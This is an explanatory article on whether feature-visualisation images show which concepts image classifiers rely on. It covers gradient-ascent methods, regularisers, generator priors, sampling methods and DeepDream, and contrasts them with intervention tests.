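# Whether feature visualisation reveals which concepts image classifiers rely on

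## What the question asks

Feature visualisation is a family of techniques for studying image classifiers, the programs that assign a photograph to a class such as "dumbbell" or "zebra". A researcher picks one part of a trained classifier and makes an artificial image to which that part responds strongly. Researchers hope that a person can tell from the image what the part responds to, and so learn what drives the classifier's decisions. Training produces a classifier by adjusting millions of numbers until its answers are mostly right. Because nobody writes its rules by hand, anyone who wants to know how it works has to study it afterwards.

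In an early example from Google, *Inceptionism* (June 2015), Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka started from random noise and gradually changed the image to raise a network's score for a chosen class. The images for the class "dumbbell" contained dumbbells, but also muscular arms. The three concluded that the network had "failed to completely distill the essence of a dumbbell", and guessed that its training photographs might never have included a dumbbell without an arm holding it. Some objects do tend to appear together in training photographs. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (2019) reports a sports jersey in 48 of 50 basketball photographs inspected from ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs used in most of this research.

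The arm in the images has at least three possible explanations.

- **The score depends on the arm.** A dumbbell photographed alone on a floor would then get a lower dumbbell score than the same dumbbell in someone's hand.
- **The network detects the arm, but the score barely depends on it.** The procedure that makes the image follows any change that raises the score, however slightly, and over many steps a weak influence can grow into a conspicuous arm. The finished image has no scale on it to show how much the arm contributed.
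- **The method of making the image put the arm there.** Without constraints these images tend to come out as noise, so researchers push them towards looking natural. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, warn that with a powerful constraint it is unclear whether a visible feature comes from the constraint, from the network or from both.

Google's 2015 constraint applied to local statistics, such as the correlation between neighbouring pixels. This constraint doesn't specify what an arm looks like, so the method is a less likely source of the arm than it would be in later work, where a second network trained on whole photographs generates the image.

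A test on real photographs would distinguish the explanations. It would compare the score for pictures of people holding dumbbells with the score for the same pictures with the arms removed but the dumbbells left in. A large drop would mean that the score depends on arms. If the score hardly changed, the next step would be to check whether the network's internal activity registers arms at all. Mordvintsev and colleagues reported no such test.

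### How the classifier gets from a photograph to a score

A photograph reaches the classifier as a grid of numbers, three per pixel, for red, green and blue. The classifier processes these numbers in layers (10 to 30 in the networks Mordvintsev and colleagues described), and each layer computes new numbers from those of the layer before. A convolutional layer does this with filters, which are small blocks of weights. The layer places a filter over one patch of the grid, multiplies each number in the patch by the corresponding weight, adds up the products and, in most designs, replaces a negative total with zero. It repeats this with the same weights at all the other positions. This produces a map with high numbers wherever the patch fits the filter.

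A *channel* is one such filter applied at every position, and a *neuron* in a convolutional layer is the filter at a single position. A *unit* is any part whose response a researcher can measure, whether a neuron, a channel or a final output. A unit's *activation* is the number it produces for a given image.

In a photograph of a hand gripping a dumbbell, channels in the first layer respond to edges and corners, such as the outlines of the bar and the forearm. Intermediate layers combine edges into shapes and components, so one channel might respond to round metal plates and another to bare skin with a fold in it. The last few layers respond to whole objects and scenes. Nothing in this arrangement separates the dumbbell from the arm. If arms help to pick out the dumbbell photographs in the training set, the classifier can learn to use arms as evidence of a dumbbell.

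The final layer has one output for each class. The network in Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, for example, had five convolutional layers, the first with 64 filters and the others with 256 each, and ended in 1,000 outputs after training on 1.2 million ImageNet photographs. Each output computes a *logit*, the score for its class, as a weighted sum of the activations just below it:

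*z* = *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*a*ₙ + *b*

Here the *a*'s are activations, the *w*'s are weights fixed by training and *b* is a constant. The last step, the softmax, turns logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing by the total over all classes. The probability of a class therefore depends on the other classes' logits as well as its own. With only two classes, a logit of 5 for "dumbbell" and 4 for "barbell" gives "dumbbell" a probability of 73%. If the barbell logit falls to 2, the probability of "dumbbell" rises to 95%, although its logit is still 5. An experiment on arms and dumbbells should therefore record both the logit and the probability.

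Much of the early work on visualising image classifiers used convolutional networks, chiefly AlexNet (2012), its close relatives, and Google's GoogLeNet (2014). The results may not hold for later designs.

### Encoding and reliance

In this literature, a *concept* is a property that people can name and recognise in images, such as stripes, a beard or an arm. A network *encodes* a concept if an observer can tell from its activations whether the concept is present in an image, for instance by training a simple classifier on the activations to predict whether the image contains an arm. A classifier *relies on* a concept if changing only that concept in images changes the classifier's output.

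A classifier can encode a concept without relying on it. Suppose the last layer before the output has two activations, *a*₁ and *a*₂. Their difference, *a*₁ − *a*₂, is high whenever the photograph contains an arm, and the dumbbell logit is their sum, *a*₁ + *a*₂. If removing the arm lowers *a*₁ by 1 and raises *a*₂ by 1, the difference falls by 2, which shows that the arm is gone, but the logit does not change. In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) make the general point that finding information in a network's last internal layer is not enough to establish that the prediction uses it.

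Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, ran 230,697 chest X-rays through pretrained networks and tried to predict the patient's sex from the activations. They scored 0.942, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They then subtracted from the activations everything that a linear formula could predict from sex, and retrained the simple classifiers that detect medical findings such as fluid around the lungs. Averaged over six networks and ten findings, the classifiers' score fell by less than 0.001. Heart failure was harder to predict from the activations (0.774), but removing it lowered performance by 0.018, the largest drop among the 24 patient characteristics they tried. The subtraction removed only the linear part of the signal, so a more flexible classifier could still recover sex afterwards. They also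 altered only the activations, not the X-rays themselves. The result for sex is good evidence that these simple classifiers made almost no use of it, but weaker evidence about a system that can use the activations in more complicated ways.

### Changing the photograph

An *intervention test* adds, removes or alters one concept in images and measures the change in output. The published test most similar to the arm-removal test is in *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations* (Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar, 2021). The researchers took photographs containing both a tennis racket and a person, covered the person with a grey box, and found that the classifier's prediction about the racket changed 63% of the time. The box itself could have caused some of those changes. But they also compared unaltered photographs, in which the classifier detected 86.6% of the rackets that appeared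 with people and 41.2% of those that appeared without. Grey boxes cannot explain that gap, though the two sets of photographs may differ in other ways, such as the size of the racket.

Companion objects do not always matter this much. With an editing tool from *Interactive Classification for Deep Learning Interpretation* (2018), erasing a person from an image changed the classifier's label from "water bottle" to "concert", but a baseball player was still classified correctly without the glove, ball or base. If two things often appear together in photographs, that is a reason to test whether removing one changes the label, but it does not show that the classifier relies on both.

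An experimenter can also reverse the test and show only the accompanying feature. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) calls such a feature "harmful" only if it triggers a class by itself, as a bare arm would if the classifier labelled it "dumbbell". Another option is to change one concept and keep the rest of the image. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos and Michaelis (2018) gave a picture of a cat the skin texture of an elephant, and a standard network of the period classified it as "Indian elephant" with 63.9% probability.

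Generated images can suggest which intervention to try. Nguyen and colleagues describe images generated to make a captioning network produce the sentence "A bird is sitting on a branch". The images showed branches but no birds. When the researchers then edited the bird out of a real photograph, the network still reported one. The example is a single photograph, but it follows the right order, using generated images to form a suspicion and then an edited photograph to check it.

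For dumbbells themselves, the nearest thing to an answer comes from Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. They collected 30 pictures of each of several concepts, arms among them, and recorded the activations that the pictures produced in a given layer. A linear classifier then separated the arm pictures from the rest, which gave them a direction *v* in the space of activations that points towards "arm". For each dumbbell photograph they computed how fast the dumbbell logit changes as the activations move a tiny distance along *v*:

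*S* = ∇*z* · *v*

The score for a concept is the share of dumbbell photographs in which *S* is positive. Arms scored higher for the dumbbell class than the other concepts did. Because the calculation used no generated images, the arm is harder to attribute to the method of generating them. But the score doesn't measure how strongly the logit depends on arms, because it counts only the sign of *S*. A network whose dumbbell logit rose very slightly for every photograph would get the maximum score. The score also doesn't show what would happen if arms were removed from the photographs, because Kim and colleagues only nudged activations.

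### Protected and proxy attributes

Relying on arms is mostly a nuisance, but relying on some other concepts can be unlawful. A *protected attribute* is a trait, such as race, sex or age, that certain decisions must not depend on under law or policy. A *proxy attribute* is an unprotected feature that correlates with a protected one, as hair length does with gender. The muscular arm could also be a proxy. If most of the arms in the training photographs belonged to men, a classifier that relied on them would score men and women with dumbbells differently, even if none of its units responded to sex itself.

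Proxies complicate the intervention test. If an auditor alters only the face in a photograph and the output does not change, the classifier may still rely on hair. The auditor has to think of each proxy and test it separately. This is one reason an image that shows concepts the auditor had not suspected would be valuable, if it can be trusted.

### Feature visualisation and attribution maps

Feature visualisation differs from another common technique, the *attribution map*, which is a heat map of the parts of one image that mattered for one output. Simonyan and colleagues presented both in the same paper. Their class image depicts what raises a class score in general, independent of any particular photograph. Their attribution map shows, for each pixel of one photograph, how much the class score would change if that pixel changed slightly, and the pixels with the largest values appear brightest.

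An attribution map of a dumbbell lying on a rack cannot reveal that the classifier depends on arms, because there is no arm in the picture to highlight. To learn about the class, someone has to go through many maps and generalise. A map can mislead even when the associated object is in view. In one of Plumb and colleagues' tennis photographs, the map suggested that the person did not matter, yet the classifier missed the racket once the person was removed. A class image gives a general answer at once, but it does not show how that answer applies to any given photograph.

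### Two views of the images

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) argue in *Feature Visualization* that generating an image from scratch separates what causes a unit to respond from what merely accompanies the cause in photographs, so an arm that appears in the generated image should be taken seriously as a possible cause. They add that the technique will never give a satisfactory understanding by itself and that researchers should combine it with other tools.

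Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) argue in *Don't trust your eyes* that feature visualisations do not explain how a network processes natural photographs, and that nobody can guarantee they are reliable without already knowing a good deal about the network. They would treat an arm in a visualisation as a reason to explore whether the classifier relies on arms, never as confirmation that it does.

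## How the images are made

Feature visualisation images come from one basic procedure, *activation maximisation*, which changes an image step by step to raise the activation of a chosen unit. *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (Erhan, Bengio and colleagues, 2009) introduced it for small networks trained on handwritten digits and tiny patches of photographs. Later researchers added constraints to keep the images from turning into noise, but every constraint also brings in something that did not come from the classifier.

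### Climbing the gradient

The procedure needs a trained network, whose weights stay fixed throughout, and a unit to study.

1. Fill an image with random numbers.
2. Run the image through the network and record the unit's activation.
3. Work out, for every number in the image, how fast the activation would change if that number rose slightly. The full list of these rates is the gradient.
4. Add a small multiple of the gradient to the image.
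5. Go back to step 2, and stop after a set number of rounds or when the activation no longer rises.

In symbols, one round is

*x*ₜ₊₁ = *x*ₜ + *ε* ∂*a*/∂*x*ₜ

where *x*ₜ is the image after *t* rounds, *a* is the unit's activation and *ε* is the step size. Step 3 sounds expensive, since a colour image 227 pixels square contains 154,587 numbers. But backpropagation, the calculation that adjusts the weights during training, gives all the rates in a single backward pass through the network.

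From the start, Erhan and colleagues rescaled the image after each step so that its overall size (the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values) matched the average for the training images. Without such a limit, there may be no maximum to find. A first-layer unit computes a weighted sum of pixel values, so doubling every pixel value doubles the sum, and the activation can grow indefinitely. With the limit, the image that activates a first-layer unit most is a copy of its filter.

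"Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network" describes a procedure that adjusts an image to maximise a unit's activation. The researchers ran it from nine random starting images for each unit, and most starts led to roughly the same pattern. This surprised them, because the activation of a unit in the third layer could easily have had many separate peaks. When they increased the image patches from 12 by 12 pixels to 20 by 20, different starts no longer led to the same pattern.

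Results are mixed for networks that classify whole photographs. Nguyen and colleagues report that different starting points often give similar images, while Mahendran and Vedaldi (2015), in *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*, got what looked like four variants of a vehicle wheel from four starting points on one unit. A single image may therefore show only one of the things that activate a unit. As a remedy, *Feature Visualization* describes making several images at once, with a reward for differences between them. For one unit, the image made without this reward had eyes and downward-curving edges, like the top of a dog's head. Some of the varied images had no eyes, which suggested that the unit responded mainly to fur texture, and the photographs that activated it included a spoon with a fur-like surface. The reward can also add unrelated details, including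 eyes.

### Which number to raise

The image depends on which of the network's numbers the procedure maximises.

| Target | Quantity raised | What the image tends to contain |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron | One filter's activation at one position | The pattern once, at that position |
| Channel | The same filter's activations at all positions | The pattern repeated across the image |
| Logit | A class's score before the softmax | Anything that raises the score |
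| Probability | The class's share after the softmax | Anything that raises the score or lowers the scores of other classes |

Most researchers who visualise a class choose the logit. The reason is visible in the gradient of the logarithm of the probability *p*ₖ of class *k*:

∇ log *p*ₖ = ∇*z*ₖ − Σⱼ *p*ⱼ ∇*z*ⱼ

The first term raises the class's own logit *z*ₖ. The second lowers the logits of all the classes, each in proportion to its current probability. In the earlier two-class example, "dumbbell" became more probable only because the barbell logit fell. An image made by maximising the probability of "dumbbell" might therefore include an arm because the arm lowers the barbell logit.

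*Feature Visualization* reports that images look better when they are optimised to increase a class's logit (its score before the softmax) rather than its probability after the softmax. The standard explanation is that the optimiser can raise the probability by lowering the scores of other classes, without making the image look more like the chosen class. The paper also mentions another possible explanation, that the softmax makes optimisation harder. However, an equivalent formula that is usually easier to optimise brought no improvement, which is weak evidence against that explanation.

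Nguyen and colleagues point out that an image made to maximise the "hartebeest" logit is likely to excite "impala" strongly too, because the two antelopes look alike. Such an image shows what hartebeests share with their relatives, but may leave out what distinguishes them. To show those differences, they prefer to maximise the probability. Logit images are therefore better for finding what counts in favour of a class, while probability images are better for finding what decides between similar classes.

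The method can also target more than a single unit. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) maximises the summed activation of several neurons that contributed to one prediction. *Probing the Probes* (2025) maximises the match between the activations and a concept direction, such as the "arm" direction of Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues. *SALVE* (2025) uses features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents a layer's activations as combinations of a few features at a time.

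### Why plain ascent ends in noise

In a typical example, Nguyen and colleagues altered a random image to raise the "bell pepper" output of CaffeNet, a close copy of AlexNet. The network classified the finished image as a bell pepper, but it was unrecognisable to a person.

The noise is mostly high-frequency. An image can be written as a sum of waves of brightness. Low-frequency waves change slowly across the picture and make up its broad shading, while high-frequency waves alternate within a few pixels and make up edges, fine texture and speckle.

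An image can produce a high activation without looking like anything, partly because many small effects add up. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, cite earlier work showing that networks behave almost linearly over short distances. If a barely visible change to one number in the image raises the activation by 0.0001, changes of that size to all 154,587 numbers would raise it by about 15. The gradient gives the right direction for each change.

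The network's design also contributes. Many layers move their filters several pixels at a time, or keep only the largest value in each small block, so some pixels influence the result through more routes than their neighbours. This gives the gradient a checkerboard pattern, which ascent copies into the image. *Feature Visualization* calls this an important part of the cause but says nobody fully understands the rest.

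The unit does respond to the speckle, but photographs rarely contain it, and Mahendran and Vedaldi argue that a classifier's behaviour is in effect unspecified for inputs unlike those it was trained on. *Probing the Probes*, a recent paper, reports the same artefacts from plain ascent. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) report in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* that these artefacts are rarer in networks trained to withstand deliberate small changes to their inputs.

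### Penalties on fine detail

The usual remedy changes the goal of the ascent to

*x*\* = argmax [ *a*(*x*) − *λR*(*x*) ]

Here *x* is any possible image and *a*(*x*) is the unit's activation for it. The regulariser, *R*(*x*), is larger for images that are less acceptable by some standard, and *λ* sets its weight. "Argmax" means the image that makes the whole expression largest, which is *x*\*.

A common choice of *R* is total variation, which adds up the jumps in brightness between neighbouring pixels. In Mahendran and Vedaldi's version each pixel contributes

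(*d*ₓ² + *d*ᵧ²)^(β/2)

where *d*ₓ and *d*ᵧ are the differences from the next pixel across and the next pixel down. With *β* = 1 their images contained isolated spikes. With *β* = 2 the spikes disappeared, but the images were blurrier. The researchers therefore decided how sharp the result would be, at least in part, when they picked *β*.

Yosinski and colleagues alternated gradient ascent steps with direct corrections to the image. One correction shrinks every pixel value by a fixed percentage, which stops a few extreme pixels from dominating. Another blurs the image slightly, which suppresses noise but also genuine edges. A bilateral filter reduces this loss by smoothing within regions while preserving strong edges.

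These penalties make the images smooth and keep their contrast moderate. They contain no information about arms or peppers, so researchers can sometimes rule them out as the source of a feature. Mahendran and Vedaldi noticed large green areas in images they reconstructed from a network's activations. Their penalty treated red, green and blue identically, so they concluded that the green probably came from the network.

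It is harder to notice what a penalty has removed. Suppose an image contains an amount *a* of a smooth pattern and an amount *b* of a fine one, and the unit's response is 3*a* + 4*b*. (In this example *a* is an amount of pattern, not an activation.) The unit gives more weight to the fine pattern. The procedure maximises

3*a* + 4*b* − ½*a*² − ½(1 + *λ*)*b*²

The terms ½*a*² and ½*b*² limit the contrast of both patterns, and *λ* adds an extra penalty on the fine one. At the maximum the slope in each direction is zero, so

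3 − *a* = 0 and 4 − (1 + *λ*)*b* = 0

which gives *a* = 3 and *b* = 4/(1 + *λ*). With *λ* = 0 the image has *a* = 3 and *b* = 4, the same proportions as the unit's weights. At *λ* = ⅓ the two patterns are equally strong. With *λ* = 9 the image has *a* = 3 and *b* = 0.4, and a viewer would see almost nothing but the smooth pattern.

The unit is the same in all three cases. Its response to a photograph with one measure of each pattern is 7. Removing the fine pattern lowers the response by 4, and removing the smooth one lowers it by 3. An intervention test would show that the fine pattern matters more than the smooth one, but the image made with *λ* = 9 suggests that the fine pattern hardly matters at all.

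In practice, a penalty acts on thousands of frequencies at once, and researchers usually choose its strength to make the images legible. Yosinski and colleagues found their settings by trying random combinations. Because these penalties remove fine detail, they could seriously bias the images for classifiers of that period. Geirhos and Michaelis found that one such network classified a cat with elephant skin as an elephant, and skin texture consists partly of fine detail.

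### Random shifts, turns and changes of scale

Another remedy moves the image about while the ascent is running. Before each step the program shifts, rotates or rescales the image by a small random amount, so that it ends up maximising the average activation over many slightly different versions:

*x*\* = argmax E[ *a*(*τ*(*x*)) ]

where *τ* is one random transformation and E is the average over all of them. *Feature Visualization* used 2,560 steps, each with a shift of up to 16 pixels, a change of scale of up to 5%, a rotation of up to 5 degrees and a further shift of up to 8 pixels.

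If a unit computes a weighted sum of pixels, averaging its response over shifted copies of an image is equivalent to blurring its filter and keeping the image still. Fine patterns that excite the unit only in one exact position therefore cancel out, while broad ones survive. In a deep network, shifting also evens out the checkerboard in the gradient, because the favoured positions fall on different pixels as the image moves. When Mahendran and Vedaldi added random shifts to an image for "tree frog", its structures became larger and crisper.

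The assumption that small movements should not matter comes from outside the classifier. It is reasonable for most objects. But if a unit depends on the exact position or angle of a fine pattern, the transformations will tend to remove that pattern from the image, and a viewer cannot tell that it was important.

Such penalties and transformations are still used. *SALVE* combines a limit on pixel values, total variation and random transformations to visualise its autoencoder features.

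### Working with waves instead of pixels

*Feature Visualization* also changed what the program adjusts. It represented the image as a sum of waves and had the program adjust a number, *z*, for each wave. The wave's strength in the image is *wz*, where *w* is a fixed weight. A step of plain gradient ascent therefore changes the wave's strength by an amount proportional to *w*². With a weight of 10 for a broad wave and 1 for a fine one, the broad wave grows 100 times as fast for the same gradient.

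This Fourier parameterisation does not penalise fine detail, since it can still produce any image and leaves the peaks of the objective unchanged. But the program stops after a limited number of steps and may settle on a different peak. *Feature Visualization* leaves open whether the parameterisation only speeds up the optimisation or also constrains it. The parameterisation adds a preference, from outside the classifier, for the balance of frequencies typical of photographs and for the usual correlations between colours, which the researchers measured in the training images.

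The method worked on GoogLeNet but did poorly on later designs. Fel and colleagues applied it to a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and repeatedly mixes information between them. They made ten images for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes and averaged the strengths of the images' component waves. The images had far more high-frequency content than ImageNet photographs. Images from older networks did not show this excess.

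Their own method, MACO (magnitude-constrained optimisation), removes the program's freedom to choose the strengths at all. Each wave in an image has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which says where its bright and dark bands fall. MACO sets every magnitude to the average over a collection of photographs such as ImageNet, and adjusts only the phases:

*x* = *F*⁻¹(*r e*^(i*φ*))

Here *r* holds the fixed magnitudes, *φ* holds the phases that the ascent changes, and *F*⁻¹ adds the waves up into an image. The method has no *λ* to choose and runs for 256 steps. It needs only two random transformations: added noise and crops that cover about a quarter of the image on average.

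In the worked sum, MACO fixes the amounts of both patterns in advance and optimises only their positions. If a unit responds to an unusual amount of fine texture, MACO can't add that texture to the image. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that an image may need to depart from the spectrum of natural photographs to show some features of a network, including spurious ones. The random transformations also lower the logits. When Fel and colleagues removed the crops and the noise, the logits rose from 5.05 to 11.7 and the images became less like photographs.

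The reason given for fixing magnitudes in MACO is that people recognise objects mainly by phase, but this may not be true of classifiers. *The Role of Frequency in Shaping Features from Artificial Vision Models* (2024) tested this by mixing the phases of images. It found that better-performing models rely more on phase, and that transformers generally do so more than convolutional networks. MACO therefore probably suits recent models better than old ones, though magnitudes may still matter to all of them.

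### Learned priors

Hand-written rules can make an image smooth, but they cannot make it look like a photograph. Images made with these rules for the "bell pepper" output show scattered pieces of shiny green skin instead of one whole pepper. Nguyen and colleagues suggest this may be because the classifier learned only the pieces, or because a program that changes individual pixels can add another piece more easily than it can assemble a whole pepper.

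*Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (2016) replaced the rules with a second network, a generator, which turns a list of 4,096 numbers into an image. Its training had two goals. The generator had to reconstruct ImageNet photographs from the activations they produced in one layer of CaffeNet, and its output had to be hard to distinguish from real photographs. The ascent then changes the list *h* instead of the pixels:

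*h*\* = argmax [ *a*(*G*(*h*)) − *R*(*h*) ]

where *G*(*h*) is the image that the generator makes from *h*, and *R* now limits the values in the list. Each step alters the whole picture in a coordinated way, and the results look almost real.

The generator reproduces what it learned from photographs, including which objects appear together. If nearly every dumbbell in its training set had an arm attached, it will tend to draw an arm with each dumbbell. Gradient ascent on the dumbbell score would remove the arm if it lowered the score, but would leave it if it made no difference. The finished image would therefore look the same whether the classifier relied on arms or ignored them.

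Later methods use stronger generators. *DEXTER* (2025) searches for words to give to a diffusion model, a network that produces realistic images by removing noise in many small steps. Its images averaged 0.94 on an automatic measure of image quality, compared with 0.37 for Yosinski and colleagues' method and 0.74 for the earlier generator approach. A high score means that the images look good, but it doesn't show how much of each image came from the classifier.

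### Matching the activations of real photographs

In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) replace maximisation with a search for an image that produces the same mix of activations inside the network as a set of real photographs. For a class, they use a random selection of photographs from that class. For an inner unit, they use patches cut from the training photographs that activate the unit most.

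For each channel, the program sorts the image's activations at all positions by size. It does the same for each reference photograph and averages the photographs' sorted lists. It then pairs the image's list with this average by rank and calculates the average squared difference. The program uses gradient descent instead of ascent, changing the image at each step to make this difference smaller.

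For example, a channel with four positions might have sorted activations of 0, 0, 1 and 5 in the reference photographs, because the pattern appears once. Ordinary maximisation would tend to produce an image that repeats the pattern everywhere, giving 5, 5, 5 and 5. That image's average squared difference from the reference is (25 + 25 + 16 + 0)/4 = 16.5, so the method penalises it. An image with the pattern in one place has a difference near zero wherever the pattern appears, because sorting discards position. Matching sorted activations therefore removes the repetition common in older images.

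Matching alone can add features to the image that the unit does not detect. For example, the reference patches for a unit that detects animal ears may also contain grass, and the image will then include grass because grass activates other channels. Görgün and colleagues therefore multiply each activation by its relevance to the unit before matching. They calculate relevance with layer-wise relevance propagation, an attribution method that starts from the unit's output and distributes it backwards among the activations that contributed to it. Grass that contributes nothing to the ear unit gets a weight near zero. The correction depends on the accuracy of the relevance scores, which come from the same family of methods as attribution maps.

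The images are much easier to recognise than MACO's, both for people in the paper's user study and for CLIP, a model that matches images to text. CLIP named the correct class for 67% of the images made from ResNet50, a standard network, compared with 13% for MACO's images and 69% for real photographs.

The choice of reference photographs matters more than the clarity of the image for judging what a classifier relies on. Görgün and colleagues use relevance weights mainly for inner units, and the basic version of their method for classes matches unweighted activations. For the dumbbell class, this version would start from photographs full of arms. If the network has channels that detect arms, the matching will put arms in the image whether or not the dumbbell logit uses those channels. Such an image is evidence of what the network encodes when given typical dumbbell photographs.

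### Sampling instead of maximising

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, analyse what a regulariser does in terms of probability. Maximising *a*(*x*) − *λR*(*x*) gives the same image as finding the most probable *x* under the distribution

*π*(*x*) ∝ exp(*a*(*x*)) · exp(−*λR*(*x*))

The second factor represents an assumption about what images are like. Penalising total variation, for example, amounts to assuming that smoother images are always more probable. The finished image reflects both the assumption and what activates the unit.

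One objection to showing the most probable image is that, in a space with many dimensions, it can be quite unlike a typical one. For example, if each pixel of television static varies independently around mid-grey, the most probable image is uniformly grey, yet static never looks like that. A maximised image can be atypical in the same way.

Zhou and colleagues propose to show a sample of images instead. They begin with the distribution of natural images, *p*, and look for a new distribution *q* in which the unit's average activation reaches a chosen level. Among all the distributions that qualify, they take the one closest to *p*, measuring closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(*q*/*p*) over images drawn from *q*. The solution is

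*q*(*x*) = *p*(*x*) exp(*βa*(*x*)) / *Z*

where *β* sets the strength of the effect and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to one. Every natural image keeps some chance of appearing, but those that activate the unit strongly become more common. A search for photographs above a fixed activation threshold works differently, since it treats everything below the threshold as worthless and tends to return many examples that only just pass.

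Their program, EnergyDPS, draws images from *q* using a diffusion model in place of *p*. At each step, the model predicts the finished, noise-free image, and the program computes the gradient of the unit's activation for that prediction. It then removes a little noise as usual and shifts the image slightly in the direction that raises the activation. Unlike DEXTER, EnergyDPS uses no text. Zhou and colleagues argue that searching through prompts limits the results to what words can describe, and that many internal features have no good verbal description.

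EnergyDPS was compared with MACO and a text-guided method on 100 features inside DINOv3, a recent vision model, with all three methods adjusted to reach similar activations. Four people and two AI models rated how clearly each set of four images conveyed a shared meaning, on a scale from 1 to 4. The average human rating was 2.92 for EnergyDPS, 1.92 for MACO and 1.95 for the text-guided method. The raters could not check whether the meaning they saw was what the feature responded to.

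Another of their experiments shows that very different images can excite a feature to nearly the same degree. They guided the diffusion model with both the feature's activation and a score for how well the image fitted a text prompt. When they increased the prompt's influence while keeping the activation between about 16 and 18, the content of the images changed markedly. The rest of the procedure therefore determines which of these images a viewer sees.

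The formula for *q* gives a precise account of what happens to companion objects. Compare dumbbell pictures with and without arms, and suppose that the arm is the only difference and adds an amount *d* to the activation. Then

(arm : no arm) in *q* = (arm : no arm) in *p* × exp(*βd*)

If 90% of the diffusion model's dumbbells have arms and arms don't affect the unit's activation, *d* is zero and 90% of the samples will have arms too. If an arm adds 1 to the activation and *β* is 1, the share rises to 96%. To tell these cases apart, a researcher would have to generate many images and compare the share that have arms with the share among images the diffusion model produces without guidance. Zhou and colleagues warn that a natural-image prior can favour plausible images over unnatural ones that matter to the classifier. The method is also slower than ordinary activation maximisation and needs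 more memory.

### Strengthening a unit in a given photograph

All these methods describe a unit in general. Someone who wants to know why a classifier mislabelled a particular photograph can start the ascent from that photograph instead of from noise. The ascent amplifies what the unit responds to in that picture. Mahendran and Vedaldi used a similar method, which they called "caricaturization", to exaggerate all the patterns that a layer detected in a picture. Google's DeepDream made the effect famous.

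*Feature Accentuation* (2024) describes two ways in which earlier attempts to amplify a single unit failed on ordinary classifiers. If nothing kept the image close to the original, hallucinated patterns spread over the whole picture. If a penalty kept the pixel values close to the original, the activation rose but the picture looked unchanged. The second failure has the same cause as noise: thousands of invisible changes can have a large combined effect while adding very little to the pixel distance.

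*Feature Accentuation* measures the distance somewhere else, in the activations of an early layer. It maximises

*a*(*τ*(*x*)) − *λ* ‖*f*(*τ*(*x*)) − *f*(*τ*(*x*₀))‖

where *x*₀ is the original photograph, *f* gives the activations of the early layer and *τ* is a random crop with added noise. Early layers contain edge detectors, which appear to respond strongly to faint pixel patterns, so the invisible solution becomes expensive. The penalty also discourages new structures in places where the photograph had nothing similar. What remains is to exaggerate details that are already there. The choice of layer is important, because distance measured in a late layer permits distortions all over the picture.

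Each step averages over 16 random crops and applies each crop to both the photograph and the altered version, so that it compares matching regions. Small crops sharpen details but produce tiny hallucinations when used alone, so the method mixes crop sizes. It uses the Fourier parameterisation and no generator. The influences from outside the classifier are the photograph and the rule that the altered version must stay close to it.

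The results can still mislead. When the researchers amplified the "school bus" logit for a photograph of an iguana, the iguana acquired bus-like features. The classifier had found nothing bus-like in the original, and "school bus" was among the logits that the photograph suppressed most. The amount of change also does not measure how much of a feature was present, because a photograph that already shows the feature perfectly has nothing left to exaggerate and does not change.

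*Feature Accentuation* adds an attribution map as a mask, so that changes are visible only where the original photograph contributed to the activation. The map uses a common scale drawn from many photographs, so the mask can be blank for a picture without the feature. Most attribution maps instead rescale their colours for each picture, which makes even a negligible contribution look bright.

The method is most useful for explaining a classifier's mistakes. In one case, a classifier labelled a photograph of a barber shop as a truck. In the amplified picture, the shop's wrinkled curtain became the side of a truck, which suggests that the curtain caused the error. Running the classifier on an edited photograph with a smooth curtain would test this.

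## How the chosen layer sets the level of abstraction

The barber-shop picture came from amplifying a single output. DeepDream, which Google published in 2015, amplifies everything that a whole layer detects, so the researcher chooses only the layer. The layer's depth largely determines whether the picture contains brush strokes or animals, and the same is true for images made from noise. Anyone looking for a particular concept, such as arms, hair or skin tone, needs to know at what depth and in what form it could appear.

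### DeepDream

The program runs a photograph through a trained network, records every activation in the chosen layer, and changes the photograph step by step to increase

*L*(*x*) = Σ *a*ᵢ(*x*)²

where the sum covers all the layer's channels at all positions. *Feature Visualization* recommends this objective for understanding a layer as a whole.

The square explains why the method exaggerates what is already there. The gradient is

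∇*L* = Σ 2*a*ᵢ ∇*a*ᵢ

so each unit influences the change in proportion to its own activation, and a unit at zero has no influence. Suppose a patch of cloud gives a bird unit an activation of 3 and a fish unit an activation of 1. If the two units respond to separate patterns, each step raises both activations by about the same percentage. At 10% a step, they reach 7.8 and 2.6 after ten steps, and the gap between them has grown from 2 to 5.2. Mordvintsev and colleagues describe this as a feedback loop. A cloud that looks slightly like a bird becomes more like one, the network detects the bird more strongly on the next pass, and eventually a detailed bird appears.

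The *DeepDream* tutorial for TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, maximises the average activation in two layers without squaring the activations. Every active unit then has the same weight within its layer, so the bird and fish units would gain equally and the gap between them would stay at 2. Two versions of DeepDream can therefore emphasise different things in the same photograph.

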